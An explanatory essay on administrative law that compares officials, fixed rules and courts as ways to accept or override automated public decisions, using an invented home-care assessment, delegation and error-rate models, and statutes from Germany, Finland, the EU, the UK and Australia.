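# Who may override an automated public decision: officials, legislators or courts

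## Who decides when a computer's answer may be set aside

Public bodies use software to score, rank and decide individual cases. *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (Sales, 2024), written by a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, gives two British examples. The Home Office has used a tool to grade visa applications by risk, and the Department for Work and Pensions has used an algorithm to pick which benefit claims to investigate. An automated output is any score, classification, recommendation or finished decision that the software produces about a case. Acceptance means letting the output stand, as the decision or as the ground for it, and an override is a decision that departs from the output in a particular case. Administrative law, which governs how public authorities use their powers, has to settle who may choose between accepting an output and overriding it.

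The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, found in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) that England and Wales have no specific legal framework for automated decisions by the state. It called developing one "the most significant current challenge in public law". By 2025 the Public Law Project had already recorded 55 automated tools in use in administrative decision-making, as it reports in *Public law litigation in the automated state*.

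### The home-care case

In an invented case, a regional care authority pays for help at home at six levels. A woman of 79 who lives alone applies, and an assessor spends an hour and a half in her flat, reading questions from a form and typing the answers into a tablet. The software uses the answers to compute level 2, which provides four hours of help a week. The assessor thinks level 4, which provides eleven hours, is right. The applicant said truthfully that she can cook and climb the stairs. But the assessor saw a scorched pan on the stove and learned that the neighbour who does the shopping and looks in every evening is moving away next month. The form has a box for family carers but none for neighbours.

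In October 2026 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman called for a law change to let assessors override the country's aged-care algorithm, as Orange City Life reported in *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

Under **official discretion**, the official handling the case chooses whether to accept or override the software's result. The assessor enters level 4, writes two lines about the stove and the neighbour, and the help starts at eleven hours a week. Perhaps nobody outside her office ever looks at the file. A colleague who had visited the same flat might have trusted the form and left the applicant at level 2. An assessor can also lower the level, entering 1 where the software computed 3, if she suspects an applicant of exaggerating.

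A **rule fixed in advance** is a statute, regulation or binding directive that sets out when outputs bind and when someone may override them. Suppose that the authority's regulation makes the score final for everyone except the terminally ill. The assessor can correct a mistyped answer but cannot change the level, so the applicant gets four hours. A different regulation could have helped the applicant, for instance by allowing assessors to add up to two levels for a documented risk of fire. In both cases, the choice is made before the applicant is assessed. According to *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a frontline official could soften a rule for one person, but softening a rule encoded in software requires redesigning the system.

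Under **court control**, judges decide afterwards, case by case, whether it was lawful to accept or override the computer's answer. The applicant receives a letter assigning her level 2 and looks for a lawyer. In England she would have to bring her claim promptly, and in any case within three months unless the court extended the time. Sales doubts that this is long enough to build a case against an opaque system, since the lawyer must find out how it works and brief experts. If the judge holds that the authority unlawfully ignored the neighbour's departure, the usual outcome is an order to decide again. The authority may then properly consider the departure and still decide on level 2.

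The judge in such a case applies tests such as whether the decision fell within the range of reasonable responses. Legal scholars call this kind of test a "standard", as opposed to a "rule", and *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in that sense. Ministries and engineers often use "standard" to mean nearly the opposite, a requirement written down beforehand. The New Zealand Law Commission appears to use this second meaning in *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), which notes that the country has no overarching "law, standards or guidance" on the subject. Below, "open standard" means a legal test such as "reasonable" or "in the public interest", whose content people work out when they apply it, and "rule fixed in advance" means a requirement whose content is settled beforehand, whatever its drafters call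 it.

### Advice or decision, lawfulness or merits

Whether the assessor decides anything depends on how the authority has set up its process. In decision support, the software advises an official who formally takes the decision. In full automation, the decision takes effect without an official considering the case. Sales distinguishes three arrangements. A human "in the loop" actively decides and treats the output as an aid. A human "over the loop" oversees the system but takes no part in individual cases. With a human "out of the loop", the system runs alone. The last two both count as full automation here because no one considers the individual applicant.

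Under the regulation that makes the score final, the care authority's assessor only collects answers, and nobody with power over the result considers it. The process therefore only looks like decision support, even though she visits every home. Decision support can also be nominal where an official has power over the result but signs whatever appears on the screen. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* warns that a human reviewer may end up legitimising an output rather than correcting it. Sales suggests conditions for telling real decision support from nominal: the official exercises meaningful oversight that is more than a token gesture, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. An assessor with discretion can meet these conditions, but one bound by the regulation cannot, however careful she is, because she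 has no authority to change the score.

The applicant has to know which kind of review she is asking for. In judicial review, a court checks whether a public decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. The judge asks whether the authority stayed within its powers, followed a fair procedure, weighed the relevant considerations and no irrelevant ones, and reached a result that a reasonable decision-maker could have reached. In merits review, a tribunal or senior official decides the same case afresh and may substitute a different result. A merits reviewer who accepts the assessor's view can set the result at "level 4".

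For most people, the remedy that matters is merits review inside the public body. The Law Commission observes that internal reviews determine many more social security, immigration and tax claims than tribunals and courts do, and that success rates at appeal are nonetheless high in some areas. This suggests that internal review misses a fair number of errors, though it does not show that most first decisions are wrong, since the people who appeal are a small subset and probably include many of the strongest cases. A reviewer also has only the powers the law gives. If the regulation makes the software's score final for assessors and reviewers alike, the senior official runs the same answers through the same software and gets level 2 again.

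### Why acceptance needs a legal basis

Accepting a computer's answer needs legal justification, as overriding it does, because a public body can do only what the law empowers it to do. For Sales, any official considering automation must first ask whether the power to make decisions this way exists. Statutes usually give a decision to a person or an office. English law has long let civil servants act in a minister's name under the Carltona doctrine, named after a 1943 case, but Sales cautions that nobody can assume the doctrine extends to a computer system. Many of the relevant statutes predate the technology. The Law Commission lists as unanswered the question of whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function.

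The problem is milder in decision support, where a human with the legal power makes the decision, but it remains. If the assessor accepts level 2 without considering the neighbour, the authority may have ignored a relevant consideration, or she may have given up a discretion that the law required her to exercise, which lawyers call fettering. If she relies on a score designed for another purpose, she may have taken an irrelevant consideration into account. Overriding the score raises the same questions, because she needs the power to depart from it and her reasons must relate to the need for care.

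*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) takes a more relaxed view of the law in the United States. Coglianese points out that an official who penalises a food processor for storing perishable goods too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain exactly how it works. American courts have long accepted validated instruments as a ground for official action, and he sees no reason for them to treat validated algorithms less favourably. The comparison works best where the law requires a measurement, as a food-safety rule about temperature does. "Need for care" is a judgment, so somebody has to decide what counts as need before anyone can validate a score against that definition.

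### Three yardsticks

Comparing the arrangements requires some agreement on what a good one would achieve, stated specifically enough that evidence can count for or against each arrangement.

**Predictability** means that similar cases have the same outcome and that people can foresee the outcome of their own. Manchanda and colleagues measured both in 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They modelled each magistrate's rulings with small decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and earlier warrants. Once the researchers set aside the rulings that no good tree could reproduce, such trees captured at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates. When they matched similar cases, they found that a magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time,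 which is close to chance. A defence lawyer could therefore forecast a ruling fairly well after learning which magistrate would hear the case, but much less well before.

These figures measure the inconsistency that critics of official discretion usually complain about, but they probably overstate it, because "similar" cases are similar only in the recorded data. The researchers checked the hearing records for a sample of the rulings that had fitted no tree. Each was explained by a data or form error, by charges outside the county that were missing from the dataset, or by a detail the magistrate had mentioned that was not in the data. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore come from magistrates paying attention to facts like the neighbour's move.

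**Accountability** means that an identifiable person or body must give reasons for a decision and that someone else can reverse it. English law does not guarantee this, because public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, although a statute or fairness may require them to. Automation also raises the question of who should answer for a decision. Sales mentions policy proposals to name an accountable official for every decision, automated or not. Where there is no such official, he thinks courts could attribute the system's results to the authority that chose to use it.

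Legal writers disagree about what an adequate reason would be. Coglianese thinks an agency could satisfy American law by describing the type of algorithm, disclosing its objective, and showing that it meets that objective at least as well as the existing process. Sales goes further for England, where he thinks courts may have to demand an explanation of the individual prediction. If an authority cannot explain how its system works, he thinks courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and send it to a human official. The home-care applicant would learn from a general account of the software that its scores agree well with experts' judgments across thousands of people, but she would need an account of her own score to discover that the form had no box for neighbours.

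**Responsiveness** means how quickly and how closely decisions fit unusual cases and new facts. Software answers in seconds, and Sales hopes that good systems will tailor help more finely than broad categories of claimant allow. He also notes that somebody may always turn up with a relevant circumstance for which nobody trained the algorithm, and then the fast answer is wrong. The assessor can act on the neighbour's move the same afternoon. A court might take many months to address it, and a regulation won't account for it until someone amends it. But the amendment helps every applicant who depends on a neighbour, while the assessor's override helps only one.

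Real systems combine the three arrangements. A statute may make the score binding with listed exceptions, let the assessor decide whether an exception applies, and give the applicant a merits review, with judicial review as a backstop. For discretionary powers, Sales favours a mixture in which software might flag cases for closer attention and human officials act as "safety-valves" for cases that a general policy treats badly. Since a country often doesn't fit clearly under one arrangement, it is more useful to ask who decides first, who can reverse the decision, and who bears the consequences of an error until it is reversed.

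Level 2 and level 4 differ by seven hours of help a week. If the software decides first and is wrong, the applicant goes without those hours while she seeks a remedy. By the time the three-month limit on a court claim expires, she has missed about ninety hours. If the assessor decides first and is wrong in the applicant's favour, the authority pays for seven hours a week that she does not need, which may leave less help for someone further down the waiting list. That error may well last longer, because the applicant is best placed to notice it and has no reason to complain.

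## What theory says about discretion, rules and courts

The home-care authority could have settled the matter of neighbours by writing a rule about them before the applicant met her assessor. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends partly on cost. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) pointed out that rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to find out beforehand what they should contain. Open standards cost more to use, because people who want to comply must work out what "reasonable" requires of them, and a judge or official must work it out again for each case.

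Whether a detailed rule is worth writing therefore depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose that a detailed regulation on informal help costs £500,000 more to prepare than a clause promising "reasonable" care, and that it saves £100 of staff and legal time per application. The regulation recovers its extra cost after 5,000 applications. In general, a rule that costs F more to write and saves s per case is cheaper once there are more than F/s cases.

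Variety, however, weakens the case for detailed rules, because each unusual circumstance needs its own investigation and its own clause. If a clause on neighbours costs £5,000 to prepare and saves £100 each time it applies, it must apply in more than fifty cases to save more than it cost. A clause for applicants whose only helper spends half the year at sea would probably never apply often enough to do so.

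Rules fit badly when lawmakers don't write them in full detail. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose and under-inclusive when it omits cases within it. Giving two extra hours to everyone over 85 who lives alone would include some people who still cycle to the shops and exclude the 79-year-old applicant with the scorched pan. An open standard may not fit better in practice. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. Drafters can make a rule as detailed as they like, and an official applying "reasonable need" may consider only two facts. A fair comparison is therefore between the rule and how officials actually apply the standard.

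Software strengthens the case for rules because it makes applying a rule to one more applicant almost effortless. It does much less to reduce the effort of discovering which circumstances should count.

### Confining, structuring and checking

Kaplow's analysis leaves open how officials should use a standard once they have one. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American professor of administrative law, had already addressed this question in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). For Davis, an official has discretion whenever the effective limits on her power leave her free to choose between courses of action. Effective limits are those that constrain her in practice, which may differ from those set by law. An assessor with six minutes per file therefore has little discretion, whatever the statute gives her. An assessor bound by a final score still has some if she can choose how to record an answer.

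Davis wanted to abolish discretion that served no purpose and to confine, structure and check the rest. Confining discretion means setting its boundaries, for example by letting assessors move an applicant up or down by at most two levels. Structuring it means governing how officials choose within those boundaries, such as through published criteria or a duty to record reasons. Checking it means having someone else review the choice, whether a supervisor, a tribunal or a judge. A rule fixed in advance can confine discretion, and a court can do some of the checking.

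He sought the optimum degree of control rather than the maximum, but he had no formula for finding it. One has to turn to the economics of delegation for that.

### When to leave the choice to the official

Economists describe delegation as a relation between a principal, here the legislature or the authority, and an agent, here the assessor. The agent knows things about the case that the principal could not have written into an instruction, but she may want something slightly different from what the principal wants. Leaving the choice to her makes sense when her private information improves decisions more than her bias worsens them.

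Suppose an authority uses a form to set an applicant's hours and must decide whether an assessor may override the result. The form's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of σ hours. The assessor knows the right number but adds b hours out of sympathy. If the harm of an error grows with its square, the average harm per case is σ² when she must follow the form and b² when she may choose. The authority should therefore let her decide when b is smaller than σ. If σ is 3 hours and b is 2, the harms are 9 and 4, so the assessor should have the last word. If the authority then improves the form until σ falls to 1, the harms are 1 and 4, and it should bind her to the score, even though she is as good at her job as before.

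Differences between assessors add to the loss from discretion. If their judgments vary around their shared bias with a standard deviation of v, the loss from delegation is b² + v². The disagreement among the Harris County bail magistrates suggests that v can be large. Even if assessors are fair on average, an authority might lose more from the variation in their judgments than it gains from what they notice.

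Delegation can be partial. When agents are biased in a known direction, the principal can often do best by capping their choices on that side and leaving them free on the other. Generous assessors would face a limit on increases, while assessors whose managers press them to save money would face a limit on reductions. The drawback of a cap on increases is that it most affects the people with the greatest unrecorded needs.

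The model also defines the right decision as the one the principal wants, which suits a firm better than a public body. An authority short of money may want to grant fewer hours than the statute requires. An assessor who fully shares the authority's aims would then count as "unbiased" in the model even though her decisions would be legally wrong. Only someone outside the authority, such as a court, is well placed to correct her.

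### How good an override has to be

Delegation theory usually pictures an official who sees the case clearly and leans a little. Real officials also make plain mistakes, and some of their overrides replace a correct output with a wrong decision. Three numbers are enough to tell when the power to override does more good than harm:

- e, the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong;
- p, the share of wrong outputs that officials catch and put right;
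- q, the share of correct outputs that officials spoil.

Out of N cases, acceptance across the board leaves eN errors. With overrides, the officials remove p × e × N of these and add q × (1 − e) × N new ones. The total falls only if the errors removed outnumber the errors added, that is, if pe > q(1 − e). Dividing both sides by qe gives the break-even condition:

p/q > (1 − e)/e

Suppose a tool decides 10,000 cases and gets 10% of them wrong. Correct outputs are then nine times as common as wrong ones (0.9/0.1), so officials who override the tool reduce errors only if they correct wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil correct ones. If they correct 40% of the wrong outputs and spoil 5% of the correct ones, the ratio is only 8. They fix 400 of the 1,000 wrong outputs but spoil 450 of the 9,000 correct ones, which raises the number of errors from 1,000 to 1,050.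 Their overrides add errors even though they are eight times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one.

Now suppose that a rule fixed in advance allows overrides only in 1,000 flagged cases, of which 400 are wrong. Within this group the bar drops to 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. With the same accuracy as before, officials correct 160 wrong outputs and change 30 right ones to wrong, which leaves 270 errors. The 600 errors in cases they may not override bring the total to 870.

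The example for court control alone again assumes 1,000 errors. If 5% of the people affected sue and 60% of those win, judges correct 30 decisions and leave 970 wrong.

| Arrangement | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance in every case | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Free override | 400 | 450 | 1,050 |
| Override in flagged cases only | 160 | 30 | 870 |
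| Court control only | 30 | 0 | 970 |

Officials need a higher ratio as the tool improves. A ratio of 2.3 is enough when 30% of outputs are wrong, but they need a ratio of 49 when 2% are wrong. If an authority buys better software without changing its override policy, officials whose overrides used to improve decisions may therefore start making them worse.

In other words, the condition is met when more than half of all overrides are corrections. With free override, 400 out of 850 are corrections, or 47%. In the flagged group, 160 out of 190 are, or 84%. The override rate, which is 8.5% with free override, doesn't show whether the condition is met, because it counts corrections and spoiled outputs alike. To find out, an authority has to compare its officials' overrides with some later evidence of who was right.

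Confined override does well in the example only because the flag picks out cases where errors are more common. A flag that picked 1,000 cases at random would include only 100 wrong outputs, and officials would then correct 40 of them and spoil 45 correct ones. Useful flags might be contradictory answers on the form, a recent change in the household, or an objection from the applicant. Outside the flagged group, only 600 of 9,000 outputs are wrong, so officials would do more good than harm there only if they corrected wrong outputs at more than 14 times the rate at which they spoiled correct ones.

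The figure for courts is, if anything, too high. It is based on the assumptions that judges never overturn a correct decision and that every winner then gets the right level, although the usual remedy is only an order to decide again. It is also based on everyone with a wrong decision having a reason to sue. If half of the errors favour the applicant, about 25 people sue and 15 win.

One ruling can still reduce errors more than thousands of overrides if it changes the tool for everyone. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 errors come from the missing box for neighbours, and a court orders the authority to add it. The next 10,000 applicants would then face about 700 errors, fewer than under any arrangement in the table. A mistaken ruling would affect just as many applicants.

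### What the count of errors leaves out

The ranking in the table depends on counting every error as equally bad. If a wrong output that stands does w times as much harm as a correct output that an official spoils, the condition for free override becomes p/q > (1 − e)/(ew). At w = 3, the required ratio falls from 9 to 3, so officials with a ratio of 8 meet the condition. Acceptance in every case then causes 3,000 units of harm, confined override 2,550 and free override 2,250. Free override causes less harm than confined override when w exceeds 1.75.

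Much of the dispute about override powers is probably about w, even when people argue in terms of accuracy. Someone who pictures a frail woman without help in the evenings will want assessors to have wide discretion, while someone who pictures an assessor cutting a correct award on a hunch will want to restrict it. A law can reflect both concerns by allowing increases freely and requiring evidence for reductions. This differs from the limit that delegation theory implies for generous assessors.

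The formula also leaves out how people come to a decision and what they owe the applicant. An authority that rightly refuses extra hours may still owe her reasons, and a conversation in her flat may matter to her as a sign of respect even if it doesn't change the outcome. These considerations favour having an official look at the case, but they don't settle whether that official should make the final decision.

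Finally, e, p and q change over time. If twenty assessors override the score because of a departing neighbour, and the designers read their notes, the next version of the form will have a box for this and e will fall. Overrides that add errors this year might then prevent enough later errors to make up for them. But p may also fall, because officials who seldom see a wrong output may stop looking for one. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a computer's output when other information shows it to be wrong.

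### From the counter to the design office

All of this assumes an official who can still choose, but Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that computers in large agencies had moved the choice away from front-line officials. They started from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of street-level bureaucrats, front-line workers whose many small decisions amount in practice to public policy. In a screen-level bureaucracy, these workers enter forms into a computer that largely determines the result. In a system-level bureaucracy, these workers are gone, and the key people are the software designers.

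Dutch student grants went through all these stages. Officials in the old grants department knew most of their applicants and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing. They could award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department occasionally saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

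The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. To automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 statute then set out the assessment in detail. After that, a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

Dutch speeding fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a computer system that turns camera data into fines. Driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast now brought a fixed fine regardless of the circumstances, even if a sign was missing, because the law made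 no exception for that.

Programmers and legal staff still choose definitions for vague terms when they convert a statute into decision trees, and Bovens and Zouridis regard this as discretion over the content of the rules themselves. The student finance software applied one reading of the provisions on travel expenses, which the administrative court rejected. An official who misread the provisions would have affected only the students on her own list, but the software applied the misreading to every student it covered.

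Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to "decision-making factories" that handle thousands of cases under a legal framework, and left open whether it held for teaching, nursing or policing. They thought automation was easy where the law has an if-then form and much harder where it lists interests for an official to weigh. Some legislatures have since made a similar distinction and forbidden full automation of discretionary decisions.

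Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, reported that computers decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Officials handled the rest, mainly cases that the system had tagged as a fraud risk or that involved another country. The system's designers therefore also chose which cases a human would see, which means they controlled the flag in the break-even model.

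Zouridis and his co-authors, however, cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who concluded that front-line discretion in such organisations survives but becomes hidden. Officials can still shape a result through the information they enter. *Automation and discretion* (De Boer and Raaphorst, 2023) used survey data on 549 Dutch inspectors to test the common assumption that automated systems curtail discretion. Automation did reduce the discretion inspectors felt they had. It also made their enforcement both more legalistic and more accommodating, but the loss of perceived discretion explained neither change.

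The two accounts are compatible. Discretion over the meaning of "need" can pass to the designers while the assessor keeps discretion over the facts. If she types "cannot cook safely" because of the scorched pan, the software may produce level 4, and the records will show that she accepted the score. She has in effect overridden it without giving a reason that a supervisor or a judge could examine. A ban on overrides can therefore make decisions look more uniform than they are and move the remaining discretion into the recording of facts, where Davis's checks reach it least.

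The designers of these systems are harder to hold accountable. Bovens and Zouridis proposed that parliament review how an agency intends to turn a new law into software, and that agencies put their decision trees online for citizens and interest groups to test. By 2020, the Dutch traffic-fine agency had a small group of developers who worked in a separate building and suggested improvements to its systems. They had no formal authority, since management had to approve each change, but Zouridis and colleagues judged that they still steered much of the software's development. Ministers and top managers remain legally responsible for choices they may barely understand.

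### Precise commands for every case

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, the legal scholars Casey and Niblett expect technology to end the choice between rules and open standards. They say advances in prediction will produce a new form of law, the microdirective, with the benefits of both and without their drawbacks. Lawmakers would enact a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands and send each person the one that fits the situation.

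Casey and Niblett, in *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, illustrate the idea with a road junction. A yield sign resembles an open standard, because the driver has to judge what is safe. A stop sign is a clumsy rule. An ordinary traffic light does better. A smart light, which adjusts to the traffic it detects, is an early microdirective. It gives the driver a plain command that already takes account of the circumstances.

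In Kaplow's terms, prediction makes detailed law easier to write. If lawmakers can easily learn from data which circumstances matter, they need not leave the content of the law to a judge, and they can avoid the inconsistency and hindsight bias that Casey and Niblett see in decisions made after the event. Their main examples concern instructions to citizens, but the idea also applies to the home-care authority. Its statute would promise adequate care, and the software would determine what "adequate" means for each applicant at the time of the decision.

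Casey and Niblett themselves say that the proposal works only if lawmakers state precisely, in advance, what the law is for. A legislature can set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour without deciding whether the aim is to reduce accidents, fuel use or pollution. An algorithm needs an objective, and an algorithm told only to minimise accidents would set the limit at zero. Somebody therefore has to give numerical weights to safety, travel time, pollution and fuel use.

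That condition is hard to meet because legislatures often write "reasonable" or "adequate" when the members who voted for the bill could not agree on anything more exact. If they leave out the weights, the designers will choose them, and the microdirective becomes an example of what Bovens and Zouridis described. The break-even formula has the same problem. Casey and Niblett define an error as an application of the law that fails to achieve its objective, so nobody can say what e is until someone has fixed the objective.

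The smart traffic light works partly because drivers broadly agree on what it should achieve and engineers can measure whether it does. Home care lacks both that agreement and a way to measure success. Two reasonable people may disagree about whether four hours of help and a lonely evening are "adequate", and more data will not resolve their disagreement.

### Individual justice and opacity

Bovens and Zouridis raise an objection that applies to any binding output, however finely tailored: when an agency converts a person's situation into data, it can lose facts that matter to justice in the individual case, which German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*. A system that then applies its rules without exception treats that person arbitrarily, even though nobody has been partial or careless, because it takes no account of how her case differs from the ones its designers had in mind.

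More data can make microdirectives fit circumstances that recur, so their defenders will propose recording the neighbour, the pan and the stairs. But an assessor has the advantage of noticing things that nobody thought of recording, without having been told to look for them. Bovens and Zouridis also ask whether the law ought to let each citizen reopen its rules for discussion from the standpoint of her own situation. Better data would not meet this concern, because even a perfectly accurate microdirective would deny her that chance.

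Individual treatment can also be unfair. The girl who got a smaller grant because she could sew had received individual attention. The officials knew their students and looked at the whole person, but their judgment partly reflected their own prejudice. Zouridis and colleagues say this is why automation made these large agencies more equitable in many respects. Anyone who defends a free power of override on grounds of individual justice has to accept that it will sometimes work against the applicant, and more often against some kinds of applicant than others.

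A right to bring in new facts seems better than a general licence to depart from the output. Bovens and Zouridis recommend a hardship clause of this kind, under which a citizen points to a circumstance that the algorithm does not cover, or to a plainly unjust result, and an official considers it. Letting applicants identify the cases for review should concentrate the wrong outputs in a smaller group, where the break-even ratio is lower, provided that people can tell when something has gone wrong. Those who can't, or who are too ill or timid to complain, still depend on an assessor who may act without being asked.

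Opacity makes each of these routes less reliable. An assessor who doesn't know whether the score already counts living alone may add hours for it a second time, which raises q. If she wrongly assumes the score covers the neighbour, she will let it stand, which lowers p. A legislator who cannot see how the software weighs its inputs cannot check a microdirective against the goal that parliament enacted, and a judge may be able to review only the result. In *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, the legal scholar Robert Weber examines the unintended consequences for the legal system if prediction made the law perfectly predictable.

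An automated system can be opaque even if it doesn't use machine learning. The Dutch child-benefit and tax systems ran on ordinary calculation rules, but Zouridis and colleagues found that even the agencies' own IT experts could not isolate those rules from the rest of the process, because staff had added to the software for years. The tax office's figure for a person's income also went into a national database, and other agencies used it for their own decisions. When an official withdrew a decision that the system had stored as a code, nobody could delete the code, and staff could only attach a note saying it was wrong.

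## What statutes and government directives prescribe

The Dutch staff could only attach a note to a wrong code because their system had not been designed to let them correct it. Legislators can require better by specifying in advance when software may decide alone and who may depart from its output. Some forbid full automation wherever the law leaves the authority a choice, and others allow it but let the person affected ask for human intervention. The European Union (EU) also regulates what the designers of certain systems must make possible. Unlike the legislatures that forbid automating such choices, Australia's Parliament authorised software to exercise discretion in August 2026.

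### Bars on full automation

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority fully automate a decision if another provision permits it and the law leaves the authority neither *Ermessen* nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is discretion over what to do once the authority has established the facts. A *Beurteilungsspielraum* is room to judge whether an open term such as "suitable" fits those facts, with only limited court review.

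This bar covers fewer decisions than it seems to, because German courts treat most open terms as having one correct application, which they can check in full. They recognise room for judgment only in special fields, such as the marking of examinations. An authority could therefore argue that "need for care" leaves it no choice in the legal sense, even when two assessors disagree about it.

Social benefits fall under a looser provision, section 31a of the tenth book of Germany's Social Code, which allows full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Both statutes also require an authority that automates to consider facts an applicant puts forward if they matter to her case and the automatic procedure would not have found them. For the home-care applicant, the neighbour's departure is such a fact. German tax law puts this duty into practice with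 a free-text field on the tax return. When a taxpayer fills it in, the return normally goes to an official.

Finland's rules on automated decisions took effect in May 2023 as a new chapter of its Administrative Procedure Act. An authority may automate a decision if it has determined in advance that nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration. If some parts do, an official may assess those and leave the rest to the software. In a home-care case, for example, an assessor could judge the applicant's kitchen while the software calculated the hours of care. The authority must write its processing rules beforehand, and the person affected must normally be able to ask it to reconsider, free of charge.

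Provisions such as Germany's section 35a apply only to fully automated decisions. If an official signs forty computed decisions an hour, section 35a does not apply, even where the law gives her discretion, although a court might still find that she never exercised that discretion.

### A right to ask for a human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The article exempts decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person may demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Public bodies mostly rely on an authorising law, which the GDPR requires only to contain "suitable measures" to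 protect the person. National legislators therefore decide whether a benefits claimant has a right to human intervention.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice widened its scope somewhat in the 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which brought in some scores that one company produces and another relies on. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of permitted cases, and to let organisations use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The change would affect public bodies less than banks, because authorisation by law would remain a separate ground.

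In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general prohibition on automated decision-making with a more permissive scheme, Articles 22A to 22D, for decisions from 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person affected, let them make representations, offer them meaningful human intervention and allow them to contest the result, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. These requirements do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in taking the decision.

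Oddly, the home-care applicant has all four safeguards if the regulation makes the score final, but none if an assessor weighs the score against what she saw in the flat. The applicant must then rely on ordinary administrative law. This is defensible when the assessor does her job, but it gives an authority a reason to overstate its assessors' involvement. Stevens & Bolton, another law firm, reports that the UK data protection regulator's draft guidance tries to close this gap. Under the draft, a decision falls outside the scheme only if the person involved has real authority, understands the basis of the output and can override it. The regulator must also write a code of practice on automated decisions, under regulations that Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) dates to 12 May 2026.

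When the bill was before the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Clement-Jones (2025) wanted to strike out the whole clause. He objected that decisions based on a postcode, nationality or sex would have weaker safeguards than those based on sensitive data, and could still be unfair or discriminatory. Health counts as sensitive data, so the stricter rules should cover most home-care assessments, but they would not obviously cover a housing list.

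### An overseer who can disregard the output

The EU's AI Act counts systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can, in any particular situation, "disregard, override or reverse the output". That person must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the body using the system must assign this role to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

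*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which gives authorities time to prepare. The earlier date applies to benefits systems. The Act will cover only "AI systems", and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. It would probably not have covered the Dutch student finance program or a home-care score that adds up points.

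An assessor also needs legal authority to use an override button. If a national regulation makes the score final, an assessor who presses "override" may be acting unlawfully, and Article 14 leaves it unclear which rule takes precedence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises EU institutions' use of personal data, discusses the related gap between an overseer's formal role and her actual influence on the outcome.

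### Software that exercises discretion

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent disabilities, and the agency that runs it processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day. The scheme's statute allows many payments only if the chief executive "is satisfied" that a condition is met. Satisfaction is a state of mind, so even checking whether a claim arrived on time formally requires a person's judgment. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the government's clause-by-clause account of a bill to amend the statute, gives this check as an example of what the agency wants to automate.

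Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026). It is now in force as Act No. 66 of 2026 (Federal Register of Legislation, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act*, 2026). According to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026), the automation provisions in the bill as introduced would start on the seventh day after the signature, which would be 27 August.

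Under the new section 59B, the chief executive may arrange in writing for computer programs to take administrative action, including action that involves a discretion, an evaluative judgment or a state of mind. Section 59C applies this power to four existing or new provisions, one on grouping supports in a person's plan and three on paying claims. The minister can add more provisions by an instrument that Parliament may disallow. If an addition involves judgment, the minister need only be satisfied that it is "appropriate". The department is already considering adding the age and residence conditions for joining the scheme.

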